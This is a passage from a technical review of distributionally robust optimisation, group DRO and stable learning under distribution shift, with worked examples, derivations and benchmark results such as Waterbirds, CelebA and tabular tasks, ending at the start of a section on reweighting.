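With coefficients of 3 and 4, R = 1 and ρ = 0.04, the worst case is 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2. Wasserstein DRO therefore amounts to ordinary regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and the penalty is the same for reliable and unreliable features.

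### Mixing known groups

If every training example has a group label, the developer can restrict the uncertainty set to mixtures of the groups, which is called *group DRO*. The groups can be environments, such as hospitals, or combinations of an outcome and a feature, such as dogs in water. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it never exceeds the largest group loss. Training against the worst mixture is therefore the same as minimising the largest group loss.

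Always training on whichever group is currently worst tends to be unstable. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps a weight for every group. After each batch of examples, the algorithm multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the model with the weighted gradient. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. For convex losses, the paper proves that the gap to the best achievable worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps.

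Group DRO limits the expected loss at any new hospital whose patients are a mixture of the training groups, but not at a hospital with a new kind of patient. V-REx, the variance penalty tested on Colored MNIST, aims to cover distributions outside these mixtures by allowing group weights below 0 and above 1.

### From the worst mixture to the standard deviation

DRO and the variance criterion are closely related. Let K environments have errors e₁, …, e_K with mean ē, and let σ be their *population* standard deviation, which divides by K instead of K − 1. Give environment k the weight tₖ/K, where the tₖ average 1, and require the chi-square divergence from equal weights to be at most ρ:

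(1/K) Σₖ (tₖ − 1)² ≤ ρ

Because the differences tₖ − 1 add up to zero, the weighted error is

(1/K) Σₖ tₖeₖ = ē + (1/K) Σₖ (tₖ − 1)(eₖ − ē) ≤ ē + √ρ σ

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is an equality when tₖ = 1 + √ρ (eₖ − ē)/σ. So the worst mixture in the ball has an error of exactly ē + √ρ σ, provided that √ρ (ē − lowest error) ≤ σ, which ensures that no weight is negative. Hu and colleagues report the same formula for groups of unequal size.

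Model A has σ = 0.146. With ρ = 1, its worst mixture puts about 68% of the weight on the fourth hospital and has an error of 0.15 + 0.146 ≈ 0.30. The formula remains exact for A until ρ reaches about 2.1.

No real mixture can be more extreme than one that puts all its weight on a single environment. For that mixture t is K in one place and 0 elsewhere, so its divergence is

(1/K) [(K − 1)² + (K − 1)] = K − 1

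For four hospitals this is 3. The tuning score with λ = 5 corresponds to a radius of λ²K/(K − 1), or about 33. Producing A's score of 0.99 requires a weight of 2.7 on the fourth hospital and negative weights on the other three, which no set of patients can have. A is wrong at most 40% of the time in any real mixture, so guessing can beat it only because the multiplier of 5 allows weights that no real mixture has.

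True DRO does not allow negative weights, so a model can never improve its objective by doing worse in an easy environment. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) draws the same contrast between DRO and a plain variance penalty, which penalises favourable deviations as well as unfavourable ones.

The radius K − 1 also gives a bound on the worst case. Setting ρ = K − 1 and converting σ to the stability error, which divides by K − 1, gives

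worst-case error ≤ average error + ((K − 1)/√K) × stability error

With four environments, the multiplier is 1.5. The bound is 0.402 for A and 0.194 for B, very close to their actual worst errors of 0.40 and 0.19. A low average error and a low stability error therefore guarantee a low worst-case error among the environments tested. The guarantee weakens as environments are added because the multiplier grows, reaching 9.9 for 100 environments. It also does not extend to environments outside the test.

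### Variance across examples and across environments

Stable learning has no environment labels to reweight by. A developer can still apply the chi-square ball to individual examples, and the same derivation then yields the standard deviation of the loss across examples. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, studied this case. They use half the chi-square divergence and a radius of ρ/n for n examples, so the robust loss is

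average loss + √(2ρ Var(ℓ)/n)

again provided no weight turns negative. Otherwise the robust loss is somewhat smaller. The reformulation has a computational advantage, because penalising the standard deviation directly usually gives a non-convex problem, whereas the robust loss is convex whenever the original loss is.

Duchi and Namkoong wanted to protect against sampling error, so their ball of distributions shrinks as the data set grows. With data from a million patients, it contains little besides the training distribution. Protecting against a different distribution at another hospital requires a fixed radius, as Hu and colleagues note when they present their own version.

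Even with a fixed radius, the penalty applies to a different variance from the one in the stability error. The variance of the loss in a pooled data set has two parts:

Var(ℓ) = average variance within environments + variance of the risks between environments

Suppose a classifier has error rates of 0.1 and 0.3 in two environments of equal size. With *0-1 loss*, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the variance of the loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 within the first environment and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 within the second, which average 0.15. The variance between the two environments' mean losses is 0.01. So differences between the environments account for only about 6% of the total variance of 0.16 that this form of DRO penalises.

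Making the error rates equal across the two environments, while keeping the same average, would not reduce the penalty. If the classifier had an error rate of 0.2 in both, the variance between them would be zero and the variance within them would be 0.16, the same total as before. With 0-1 loss, the total is always p(1 − p), where p is the average error. This identity does not hold for other losses, and a model with more even errors may then have a lower penalty. But a method that uses only pooled examples cannot distinguish a patient who is hard to predict everywhere from one who is hard to predict because the hospital is different.

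### The charge of over-pessimism

The most common complaint about DRO is that its uncertainty set has to be very large to include the distributions a model will encounter. Training then concentrates on implausible cases and produces a model that makes low-confidence predictions, in the extreme case giving every class the same probability. Liu and colleagues make this complaint in both of their papers. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeats it as a reason to prefer stable learning.

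Hu and colleagues found a less obvious problem that affects classifiers. They prove that with 0-1 loss and an f-divergence ball, the model with the lower average error also has the lower worst-case error, unless the worst case has already reached 1. This is because every mistake adds the same loss. The worst weighting shifts weight from the right predictions to the wrong ones, and for a given radius, the amount it can shift depends only on how many there are of each. The classifier with errors of 0.1 and 0.3 therefore has the same worst-case error as the one with errors of 0.2 and 0.2, whatever the radius. For a chi-square ball with ρ = 1, that error is 0.2 + √0.16 = 0.6.

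Developers train on smooth substitutes for 0-1 loss, which distinguish slightly wrong predictions from badly wrong ones. Hu and colleagues show that the problem largely persists with these losses. With unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, DRO with common losses still leads to the best classifier for the training distribution. With finite data and a restricted model that outputs a single number, any solution of DRO is also a point where the gradient of ordinary training with a steeper loss is zero. A steeper loss gives more influence to outliers, some of which may be wrongly labelled.

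Despite this second result, the two methods can produce different classifiers. A linear model fitted with a steeper loss can draw a different boundary, but nothing directs the difference towards the groups that matter. Hu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on eight data sets, grouped by class and in four cases also by subcategory. They measured the worst error over mixtures of the groups within a KL ball of radius 0.5. DRO on individual examples improved on ERM in only two of the twelve comparisons, and tied in one. DRO on the groups improved on ERM in eleven, but its error on the original distribution was higher than ERM's, also in eleven comparisons. On the *letter* data set, with classes as groups, DRO on the groups reduced the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%.

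More recent results for DRO without groups are also weak. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) cites evidence that chi-square, KL and Wasserstein DRO do not handle real shifts in tabular data.

But this is not an argument for stable learning in particular. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticises DRO as over-pessimistic, but it also says that no current method for unknown test distributions, including stable learning, has shown a significant improvement over ERM.

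A worst-case guarantee may also be the wrong goal if the developer knows something about the coming shift. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) analyses the error in the environment where the model is deployed, rather than in the worst environment in the ball. It compares DRO with *robust satisficing*, in which the developer sets an acceptable loss and limits how quickly the loss can exceed that level as the distribution moves away from the training data. When both methods are tuned with the same partial knowledge of the size or direction of the shift, neither is better in every case.

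### What group labels add

Group DRO addresses the criticism that DRO is too pessimistic by allowing fewer kinds of shift. It can move a lot of weight between groups but none between examples within a group. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on three tasks in which a feature predicts the outcome for most but not all training examples. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

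With standard settings, group DRO substantially improved worst-group accuracy over ERM only on Waterbirds, from 60.0% to 76.9%. Both methods reached 41.1% on CelebA, and group DRO was hardly better on MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to fit every training example almost perfectly, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had no high-loss group to focus on. The errors appeared only on new examples, mostly from rare groups whose training examples the network had memorised without learning what they had in common.

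Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit to the training data, either with a much stronger penalty on the size of the network's weights or by stopping training early. Under the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for ERM, and on CelebA it was 86.7% and 37.8%. The penalty had made ERM worse, however, so a fairer comparison tunes each method separately. The table below gives the test accuracies after that tuning. *Upweighting* is ordinary training that draws equally often from every group.

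| Data set | ERM: average / worst group | Upweighting: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

These gains are large compared with the one to four points lost in average accuracy. On the two image tasks, simple upweighting achieves most of the gain, so the group labels matter more there than the worst-case objective does. Upweighting fails on MultiNLI, where group DRO still works. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, the group DRO solution also minimises the loss under some fixed weighting of the groups. But finding that weighting is as hard as solving the DRO problem, and for neural networks such a weighting may not exist.

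Part of the gain on Waterbirds came from a correction for group size. Small groups have a larger gap between training and test loss, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples, with C chosen on validation data. This raised worst-group accuracy under the strong penalty from 84.6% to 90.5%. Group DRO still needs regularisation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that without it, group DRO can produce a classifier as biased as ERM's.

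Recent work extends the method to shifts that a simple mixture of groups does not cover. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) deals with groups whose own distributions are uncertain. *TPO* (2026), a method for training language models on people's preferences, sets separate limits on how much the prompts can change within each group (covariate shift) and how much people's preferences for a given prompt can change (concept shift). In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), the groups are patients who had different combinations of medical tests, so the model receives different features for each group.

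In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) apply group DRO to TabPFN-3, a pretrained network that predicts an outcome by comparing a new case with labelled examples supplied as input. In their simulation, two common groups made up 90% of those examples and two rare groups made up the other 10%. TabPFN-3 had a mean accuracy of about 66% over the four groups but only 31% in the worst. For a typical case from a rare group, 23% of the network's attention went to examples from the same group. Retraining 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the network) with group DRO raised this share of attention to 56% and improved worst-group accuracy. They had no group labels, so they used clusters of similar examples instead. Over five tabular benchmarks, the adapted network had a substantially higher average worst-group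 accuracy than the original network and the other robust methods they tested that didn't use true group labels.

### Stable adversarial learning

Liu and colleagues' *stable adversarial learning* (SAL) keeps the Wasserstein ball but changes its shape. They assume that features divide into *stable* ones, which predict the outcome in the same way in every environment, and *unstable* ones, which add no information about the outcome once the stable features are known. In a photograph of a bird, the bird itself provides the stable features and the background provides the unstable ones. Changing a stable feature while keeping the outcome fixed creates examples that contradict the true relation between them, such as a picture of a duck labelled as a sparrow. Training on these examples makes the model rely less on the features it should use.

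SAL therefore makes stable features expensive to move. It multiplies the movement in feature j by a weight wⱼ of at least 1 before squaring, which changes the result for linear regression to

worst-case root-mean-square error = R + √ρ × √(Σⱼ (bⱼ/wⱼ)²)

A large wⱼ almost removes the penalty on the coefficient bⱼ. In the example with coefficients of 3 and 4, giving the second feature a weight of 10 lowers the worst case from 2 to about 1.6, and nearly all of the remaining penalty falls on the first feature.

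The weights have to come from somewhere, and SAL learns them from training data with environment labels. It repeats these steps:

1. With the weights fixed, move the training examples to raise the loss, and train the model on the moved examples.
2. Compute the model's average loss over the training environments, plus α times the largest difference in loss between any two of them.
3. Adjust the weights in the direction that lowers this total, keeping the smallest weight at 1.

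Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting ball lies inside the ordinary ball of the same radius. Reducing the radius would also shrink the ball, so the advantage depends mainly on which distributions remain in it.

Their simplest simulation has a stable feature S, with Y = 5S + S² + noise, and an unstable feature V = αY + noise. α is 1 for 180 training examples and −0.1 for 20, and it ranges from −2 to 2 across the test environments. As the radius grew, ordinary Wasserstein DRO shrank the coefficients of both features, as the formula for linear regression predicts. Its errors became more even across environments but stayed well above ERM's average error. SAL shrank mainly the coefficient of V, and it had both the lowest average error and the smallest spread.

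In a larger simulation the outcome Y influenced the unstable features, and this link weakened from one environment to the next. ERM's error rose from 0.28 in the first training environment to 0.82 in the most distant test environment. Wasserstein DRO, although designed for robustness, did worse than ERM, with its error rising from 0.28 to 1.17. IRM's error rose from 0.29 to 0.50. SAL started higher, at 0.32, but ended at 0.46. When the unstable correlation came from biased selection of the examples, IRM was about as stable as SAL but had a slightly higher average error.

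Liu and colleagues trained models on real house sales from King County in Washington State, using houses built between 1900 and 1919, and tested them on houses built up to 2015. SAL had the lowest average error and stability error, but was less accurate than IRM and Wasserstein DRO on the oldest houses, which resemble the training data. On a version of Colored MNIST with most training images from one environment, SAL reached 57% accuracy, compared with 51% for IRM, 48% for Wasserstein DRO and 8.5% for ERM. Guessing gives 50%, and a model that recognised the digits perfectly would reach about 80%, so SAL avoided relying on the misleading colour but learned little about shape.

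SAL learns which features to protect from environment labels, which stable learning has to do without.

### Measuring how small a shift does damage

In DRO the developer fixes the size of the shift and trains a model to limit the loss. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, turn this round to evaluate a model that already exists. They fix a level of loss r that would be unacceptable and look for the smallest shift that produces it:

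minimise over Q: cost of changing P into Q, subject to E_Q[ℓ] ≥ r

A model is more stable if it takes a larger shift ρ to raise its error rate to a chosen limit r. For mixtures of the four hospitals, the chi-square formula gives this shift as ρ = ((r − ē)/σ)², provided no weight is negative. The choice of r can reverse the ranking of the models. At r = 0.30, model B is more stable, because its worst error is 0.19, while model A reaches the limit at ρ = 1.06. At r = 0.16, A is more stable, because B fails without any shift and A fails at ρ = 0.005.

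Blanchet and colleagues do not need environment labels, because they combine the two ways of changing a data set, moving examples and reweighting them. Moving an example from ẑ to z and changing its weight from 1 to w costs

θ₁ w d(z, ẑ) + θ₂ φ(w)

where d is the squared distance between the features, the outcome stays fixed, and φ is non-negative with φ(1) = 0. An infinite θ₁ permits only reweighting, which represents a change in the mix of cases. An infinite θ₂ permits only movement, which represents corrupted measurements. With both finite, a duality result similar to the one for Wasserstein DRO yields the *most sensitive distribution*, the cheapest one that does the damage. In it, each example has moved to where the loss has risen most for the cost, and the examples with the highest resulting values have gained weight. For KL-type reweighting the weights again grow exponentially. A developer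 can inspect this distribution to see which patients or features the model is most vulnerable to.

For classifiers judged by their error rate, reweighting alone gives no information beyond the average error, for the same reason as in Hu and colleagues' theorem. If a fraction p of the predictions is wrong, the smallest change in weights that raises the error rate to r gives every wrong prediction the weight r/p and every right one the weight (1 − r)/(1 − p). The size of this change depends only on p and r, so two models with an average error of 0.15 would get the same result, however unevenly their errors fall across hospitals.

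The difference comes from moving cases, because the penalty for moving a case depends on how far it lies from the nearest point where the classifier would be wrong. The result then also depends on the scale of the features and on the ratio of θ₁ to θ₂. For example, someone has to decide what size of error in a patient's recorded age should count as much as doubling the number of such patients.

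## Stable features and the assumption that something stays the same

Robust optimisation requires a developer to decide how far the test distribution may move from the training distribution. Stable learning instead assumes that one part of the distribution stays fixed, however far the rest moves.

Some such assumption is unavoidable. A classifier with an error rate of 0.1 in one environment has an error rate of 0.9 in a second environment with the same features but every outcome reversed. Every classifier averages 0.5 over such a pair, so no training method can beat guessing unless some assumption rules the pair out.

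Like stable adversarial learning, the 2018 paper by Kuang and colleagues divides the features X into stable ones, S, and unstable ones, V. It assumes that in every environment

P(Y | S, V) = P(Y | S), with the same P(Y | S) everywhere

So V adds nothing once S is known, but it can still correlate strongly with Y, because it can correlate with S.

The assumption makes P(Y | X) the same in every environment, so the environments differ only by covariate shift. Any environments that differ only by covariate shift also satisfy the assumption if S contains all the features. The assumption is therefore stronger than covariate shift only when V is not empty, meaning that some features are superfluous.

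*Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that the mean of Y given S stays the same: E[Y | S, V] = E[Y | S] = f(S). For a yes-or-no outcome, this is equivalent to assuming that the whole distribution of Y given S stays the same, since the mean is the probability of "yes". For a numerical outcome it is a weaker assumption, because the noise around the mean can differ between environments. A model that has learned f exactly may therefore have a larger error at one hospital than at another.

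### The minimal stable variable set

The 2018 assumption does not single out one S, because adding further features to S never breaks it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, define a unique one. They call S a *stable variable set* if, in the training distribution,

E[Y | S] = E[Y | X]

A *minimal stable variable set* is a stable variable set that contains no smaller stable set. At least one always exists, because the full set of features is stable and one can remove features until the remaining set contains no smaller stable set.

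Uniqueness also requires every combination of feature values to have positive density in the training distribution. Xu and colleagues prove that the overlap of two stable sets is then also stable. If {A} and {B} are both stable, the expected outcome can be written as a function a(A) or as a function b(B), so a(A) = b(B). Because every value of A occurs with every value of B, A can vary while B stays fixed. Since b(B) doesn't change, a(A) can't change either, so the expected outcome is a constant and neither feature is needed. For larger sets, the same argument works with the shared features held fixed. If there were two different minimal stable sets, their overlap would be a smaller stable set, so they would not be minimal.

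If some combinations never occur, there can be several minimal sets. Suppose every dog in the training pictures is in water and every cat is on land. The animal and the background each predict the label perfectly, so {animal} and {background} are both minimal stable sets, and the data give no reason to prefer one over the other. Xu and colleagues consider their condition reasonable because data always contain some uncertainty. Their condition is hard to accept for a table of weight, height and body mass index, where any two columns determine the third, or for pixels, since most combinations of pixel values don't look like a photograph.

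Xu and colleagues also prove that stable sets are optimal under covariate shift. For squared error the reason is visible in a standard decomposition of a model's test error:

E_test[(Y − f(X))²] = E_test[Var(Y | X)] + E_test[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

No model can change the first term. The second is zero if f(X) = E[Y | X], and a model restricted to the features in S can achieve this if and only if S is a stable set. The theorem also covers cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes. The theorem assumes that the training and test distributions have the same *support*, meaning the same set of possible feature values, and that the learning algorithm can approximate any conditional expectation. It does not cover outcomes with more than two classes or absolute error, for which the best prediction is the median.

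Every stable set is optimal in this sense, including the set of all features. The minimal set is special only because it is the smallest stable set, so the theorem is no reason to expect better accuracy from leaving V out. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a stability error of zero, because the first term can differ between environments.

### Direct causes and the Markov boundary

A similar concept in statistics is the *Markov boundary* of Y, the smallest set of features that makes Y independent of all the others. It preserves all the information the features contain about the distribution of Y, while the minimal stable set preserves only the information about the mean, so the minimal stable set always lies inside the Markov boundary. In the table below, N and M are independent noise, and U is an unrecorded cause.

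| How the data arise | Recorded direct causes of Y | Minimal stable set | Markov boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X₁ + g(X₂)N | X₁, X₂ | X₁ | X₁, X₂ |
| Y = X₁ + N, X₂ = Y + M | X₁ | X₁, X₂ | X₁, X₂ |
| Y = U + N, X₁ = U + M | none | X₁ | X₁ |

The first row adapts an example from Xu and colleagues. Y is the length of a hospital stay, X₁ sets the expected length, and X₂ affects only how much the length varies. X₂ doesn't help minimise squared error, but it is needed to predict a range of likely lengths. In the second row, X₂ is an effect of Y, such as a symptom. If N and M are normal with the same variance, the best prediction is (X₁ + X₂)/2, which gives the symptom the same weight as the cause.

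Xu and colleagues nevertheless identify the minimal stable set with the direct causes of Y in what they call typical cases, where Y = f(S) + noise and the noise is independent of all the features. A cause can keep the same effect when its distribution changes. For example, a change in which patients receive a drug need not change what the drug does. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, cite a proof that with additive noise the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case squared error over all shifts that leave the mechanism producing Y unchanged.

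But the definition of the minimal stable set does not involve interventions. If X and Y are jointly normal and correlated, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" fit the data equally well, and {X} is the minimal stable set either way. A method that finds this set in a single data set has therefore not found causes, unless the developer already knows that the features include no effects of the outcome and no stand-ins for hidden causes. The 2018 paper's example of stable features is the ears, noses and whiskers of cats, which are effects of being a cat. Kuang and colleagues call their stable features "causal" but concede that some might better be described as having a "structural relationship with the outcome", a description that fits the mathematics better.

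The distinction matters in medicine. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes one strategy that keeps the features around the outcome in a causal graph, including its effects, and another that keeps only its causes. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of those without it. At a clinic where half the patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has a 0.9 probability of having the disease. At a clinic where only 10% have it, the probability is 0.5. The disease produces the symptom in the same way at both clinics, but P(Y | X) differs between them unless X includes the causes that account for the difference in prevalence.

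Excluding all symptoms is safer but can waste information. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give a skin cancer example with two symptoms. A difference in skin tone between two populations changes how one symptom appears but may not affect the other. If it doesn't, the causes plus that other symptom are as invariant as the causes alone and may predict better. Kostin and colleagues prove that choosing reliably between two such models, when their squared errors differ by Δ, takes on the order of 1/Δ labelled cases from the new population. Stable learning has no such cases, so the choice must rest on background knowledge.

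### The argument for predicting from stable features alone

The case for ignoring V has four premises:

1. The outcome depends on S in the same way in every environment, and V adds nothing to S.
2. The records contain all of S.
3. Every kind of case in the test data can also occur in the training data.
4. The model cannot express the true relation exactly, or has too few examples to learn it.

If these conditions hold, ordinary training may put weight on V, which would make the model's accuracy depend on how V correlates with S in each environment.

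### Does the relation stay the same?

Whether P(Y | X) stays the same depends on the kind of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of covariate shift in computer vision to people labelling images consistently across data sets. But *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular data sets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in P(Y | X) were the most common. Peng Cui co-wrote the 2023 paper, so this challenge to the premise comes from within stable learning.

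Five data sets are too few to show how common concept shift is in general, but an example shows how it arises. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens* that US states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so identical households in different states can have different chances of receiving them. Selecting different household features cannot remove this difference. Adding a column for the rules would turn it into a covariate shift, but a state with new rules would then lie outside the training data.

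The way people collect data can also break the premise. *TAFFY* (2026), which introduces a model for tabular data, includes a procedure that creates artificial environments by giving more weight to rows near a random point in feature space. This leaves P(Y | X) unchanged because the selection depends only on the features. Selection that depends on the outcome is different. Suppose half the patients with a given S survive, and a yes-or-no feature V is unrelated to survival among them. If a registry keeps 90% of the records in which V matches the outcome and 10% of the others, V predicts survival in the registry with probability

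0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

V now helps a great deal in predicting the outcome, even when S is known, but it would be misleading at a registry with the opposite bias. The 2018 simulations use this kind of selection, so they violate the 2018 assumption wherever S leaves the outcome uncertain. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem in their simulations by comparing V with f(S), the predictable part of the outcome, instead of with Y.

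### When causes are missing from the records

Both papers by Kuang and colleagues assume that nothing important is missing. The 2018 paper rules out unobserved confounders, and the 2020 paper by Kuang and colleagues assumes that the data include all the stable features. If a cause U is missing, the relation between Y and the recorded causes C averages over U:

Pₑ(Y | C) = Σᵤ P(Y | C, U = u) Pₑ(U = u | C)

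If Pₑ(U | C) differs between environments, Pₑ(Y | C) differs too, even when the mechanism P(Y | C, U) is the same everywhere.

Zuo and Wang show that a feature with no effect on the outcome can be valuable in this situation. In their example

Y = C₁ + C₂ + ε_Y and X = C₁ − C₂ + ε_X

where C₁, C₂ and the two noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and nobody records C₁. Using C₂ alone, the best prediction is C₂, with a mean squared error of 2. Using X as well, it is 1.5C₂ + 0.5X, with an error of 1.5, because X carries information about C₁. The table shows what happens to these two models if the environment then changes.

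| Change in the test environment | Error using C₂ | Error using C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of C₁ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise in X with variance 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

Extra noise in X with variance δ² gives the larger model an error of 1.5 + δ²/4, so the causal model is better only when δ² exceeds 2. Zuo and Wang propose checking the unlabelled test features before deciding whether to use X, since extra noise increases the variance of X. This improved predictions in their simulations and two applications, though only slightly in the one on census incomes.

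Hidden confounders can also mislead methods that look for invariance. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, Y rises with X within every environment, but a hidden confounder has a different mean in each environment, which makes Y fall with X in the pooled data. Ordinary regression learned the wrong direction, and IRM, V-REx and group DRO behaved similarly.

Evidence from real tabular data favours using more features. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models on 16 prediction tasks. In every task, models that used all the features were more accurate than models that used only causal features, both in the original domain and in new ones. Restricting a model to causal features also did not reduce the drop in accuracy when it moved to a new domain.

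Reddy and colleagues used the same way of sorting features and give average accuracies for XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method:

| Features | Original domain | New domain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 points |
| Causal and arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 points |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 points |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the arguably causal features. The list of causal features was deliberately conservative, so the smallest models probably lacked real causes. This is therefore a fair test of what a cautious analyst can achieve with real records, but a poor test of what happens when all of S is available. Zuo and Wang cite an argument that many of the benchmarks contain shifts that leave the spurious correlations intact, which would make ordinary training look more robust than it is.

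### Letting the prediction rule change

Some recent work does not look for a single rule that holds in every environment. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, argue that the relation between an image's content and its label can depend on the environment. Their method, LADDER, learns one representation of content and another of style, such as habitat or lighting. It fits a separate classifier on the content for each training environment, then freezes the classifiers. For a new environment, it compares the style of the unlabelled images with the style of each training environment and averages the classifiers, giving more weight to those from the most similar environments.

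The theory behind LADDER includes a case in which the right rule depends on a single number c. If c = 3 in the new environment, a fixed rule suited to c = 1 has an excess loss roughly proportional to (3 − 1)² = 4, and more training data will not reduce it. If LADDER's weighted classifiers amount to a rule for c = 2.5, the excess loss is roughly proportional to (3 − 2.5)² = 0.25. LADDER has a lower loss than the fixed rule whenever its weights bring it close enough to the right value of c.

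On FMoW, a collection of satellite images with 62 kinds of land use, LADDER reached 50.2% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for both ERM and IRM. Averaging the same classifiers with equal weights gave 49.7%, so matching styles contributed little. Accuracy did not become much more even either. In the worst region it was 31.5%, against 30.7% for ERM, a difference smaller than the variation between ERM's runs. Matching mattered more on iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs of wildlife, where LADDER reached 61.7%, equal weights 44.4%, ERM 42.3% and IRM 34.6%. But on a score that counts all species equally, LADDER was barely ahead of ERM (11.6% and 11.2%), so most of the gain must have come from common species.

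LADDER needs environment labels in training and unlabelled images from the test environment, neither of which stable learning has. It also still relies on something staying the same, because it assumes that environments with similar styles have similar prediction rules. Two hospitals that have similar patient records but differ in who pays for treatment would violate that assumption.

### Cases that the training data do not contain

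If a hospital has treated only adults, its records do not define P(Y | X) for children. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a shift in Y given X is ill-defined when two environments have different supports. In such cases, nobody can use the training data to check the invariance assumption.

Ignoring V reduces the number of cases the training data must cover. Suppose the training pictures show dogs and cats on grass and in water, in every combination, and the test pictures show them on snow. A model that uses only the animal needs no training pictures with snow. A model that uses the whole picture may go wrong on snow, even if it is perfect on grass and water, because nothing in training determined how it should respond to snow. Even unlimited training data from grass and water would not remove this advantage of dropping V. The theorem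 of Xu and colleagues does not cover this case, because it assumes equal supports. The advantage also depends on the background being as irrelevant on snow as it was elsewhere.

### Imperfect models and limited data

When the supports do match, the benefit of removing V depends on the fourth premise. Under pure covariate shift, E[Y | X] equals f(S), which does not depend on V. A flexible model with enough data learns this function by ordinary training, so removing V gains nothing. Reddy and colleagues cite the stronger result that maximum likelihood, a form of ordinary training, is minimax optimal under covariate shift if the class of models contains the true relation.

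Kuang and colleagues accept much of this in their 2018 paper. They write that ordinary least squares is enough when there are a few discrete features and a large data set. If there are many features but only a few matter, regression with a penalty on the coefficients also works. But when many features matter and examples are scarce, the penalty removes some stable features from the model, and the coefficients on the remaining features absorb part of the missing effects. How much they absorb depends on the correlations in the training data.

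The 2020 paper adds misspecification. Suppose the outcome is a linear function of S plus a curved part g(S), and the developer fits a straight line. If a single unstable feature V has mean zero and is uncorrelated with S, its least-squares coefficient in a large sample is

E[V g(S)] / E[V²]

This is not zero if V correlates with the curved part, even though V has no effect on the outcome. V then substitutes for the missing curve, which improves predictions in environments that resemble the training data but worsens them where the correlation has the opposite sign. Kuang and colleagues knowingly give up that improvement. Removing V still doesn't make the model fully stable, because a straight line fitted to a curve is accurate only over the range of S for which it was fitted.

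A developer could also respond with a more flexible model or more data. Flexibility alone is not enough, though, as the Waterbirds networks showed.

Xu and colleagues ran a simulation that satisfies covariate shift exactly, and removing V still improved prediction. They generated five stable and five unstable features, and selected training examples in which two of the unstable features were close to f(S). At the selection strength they used for this test, a gap of 0.5 between one of these features and f(S) cut an example's chance of selection to about 1%, and a gap of 1 cut it to about 0.01%. They then trained small neural networks on varying numbers of the highest-ranked features and tested them in ten environments, half of which had the opposite correlation. The networks predicted best with exactly the five stable features. Adding the other five would have done no harm with unlimited data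 and a fully flexible model. The extra error therefore came from the limits of the networks and from having only 10,000 training examples, very few of which had V far from f(S).

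## Reweighting the training data until features are independent

The best-known stable learning algorithms are for developers who don't know which features are unstable and so can't simply leave them out. The algorithms keep every feature and weight the training examples so that the features become independent of one another. Under the invariance assumption, an unstable feature V helps predict the outcome only through its correlation with the stable features S. Once the weights remove that correlation, V no longer helps predict the outcome.

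This is importance weighting with an unusual target. The developer has no test distribution to put in the numerator, so the algorithms use an artificial one in which all the features are independent:

w(x) = p_independent(x) / p_train(x)

### Balancing one treatment

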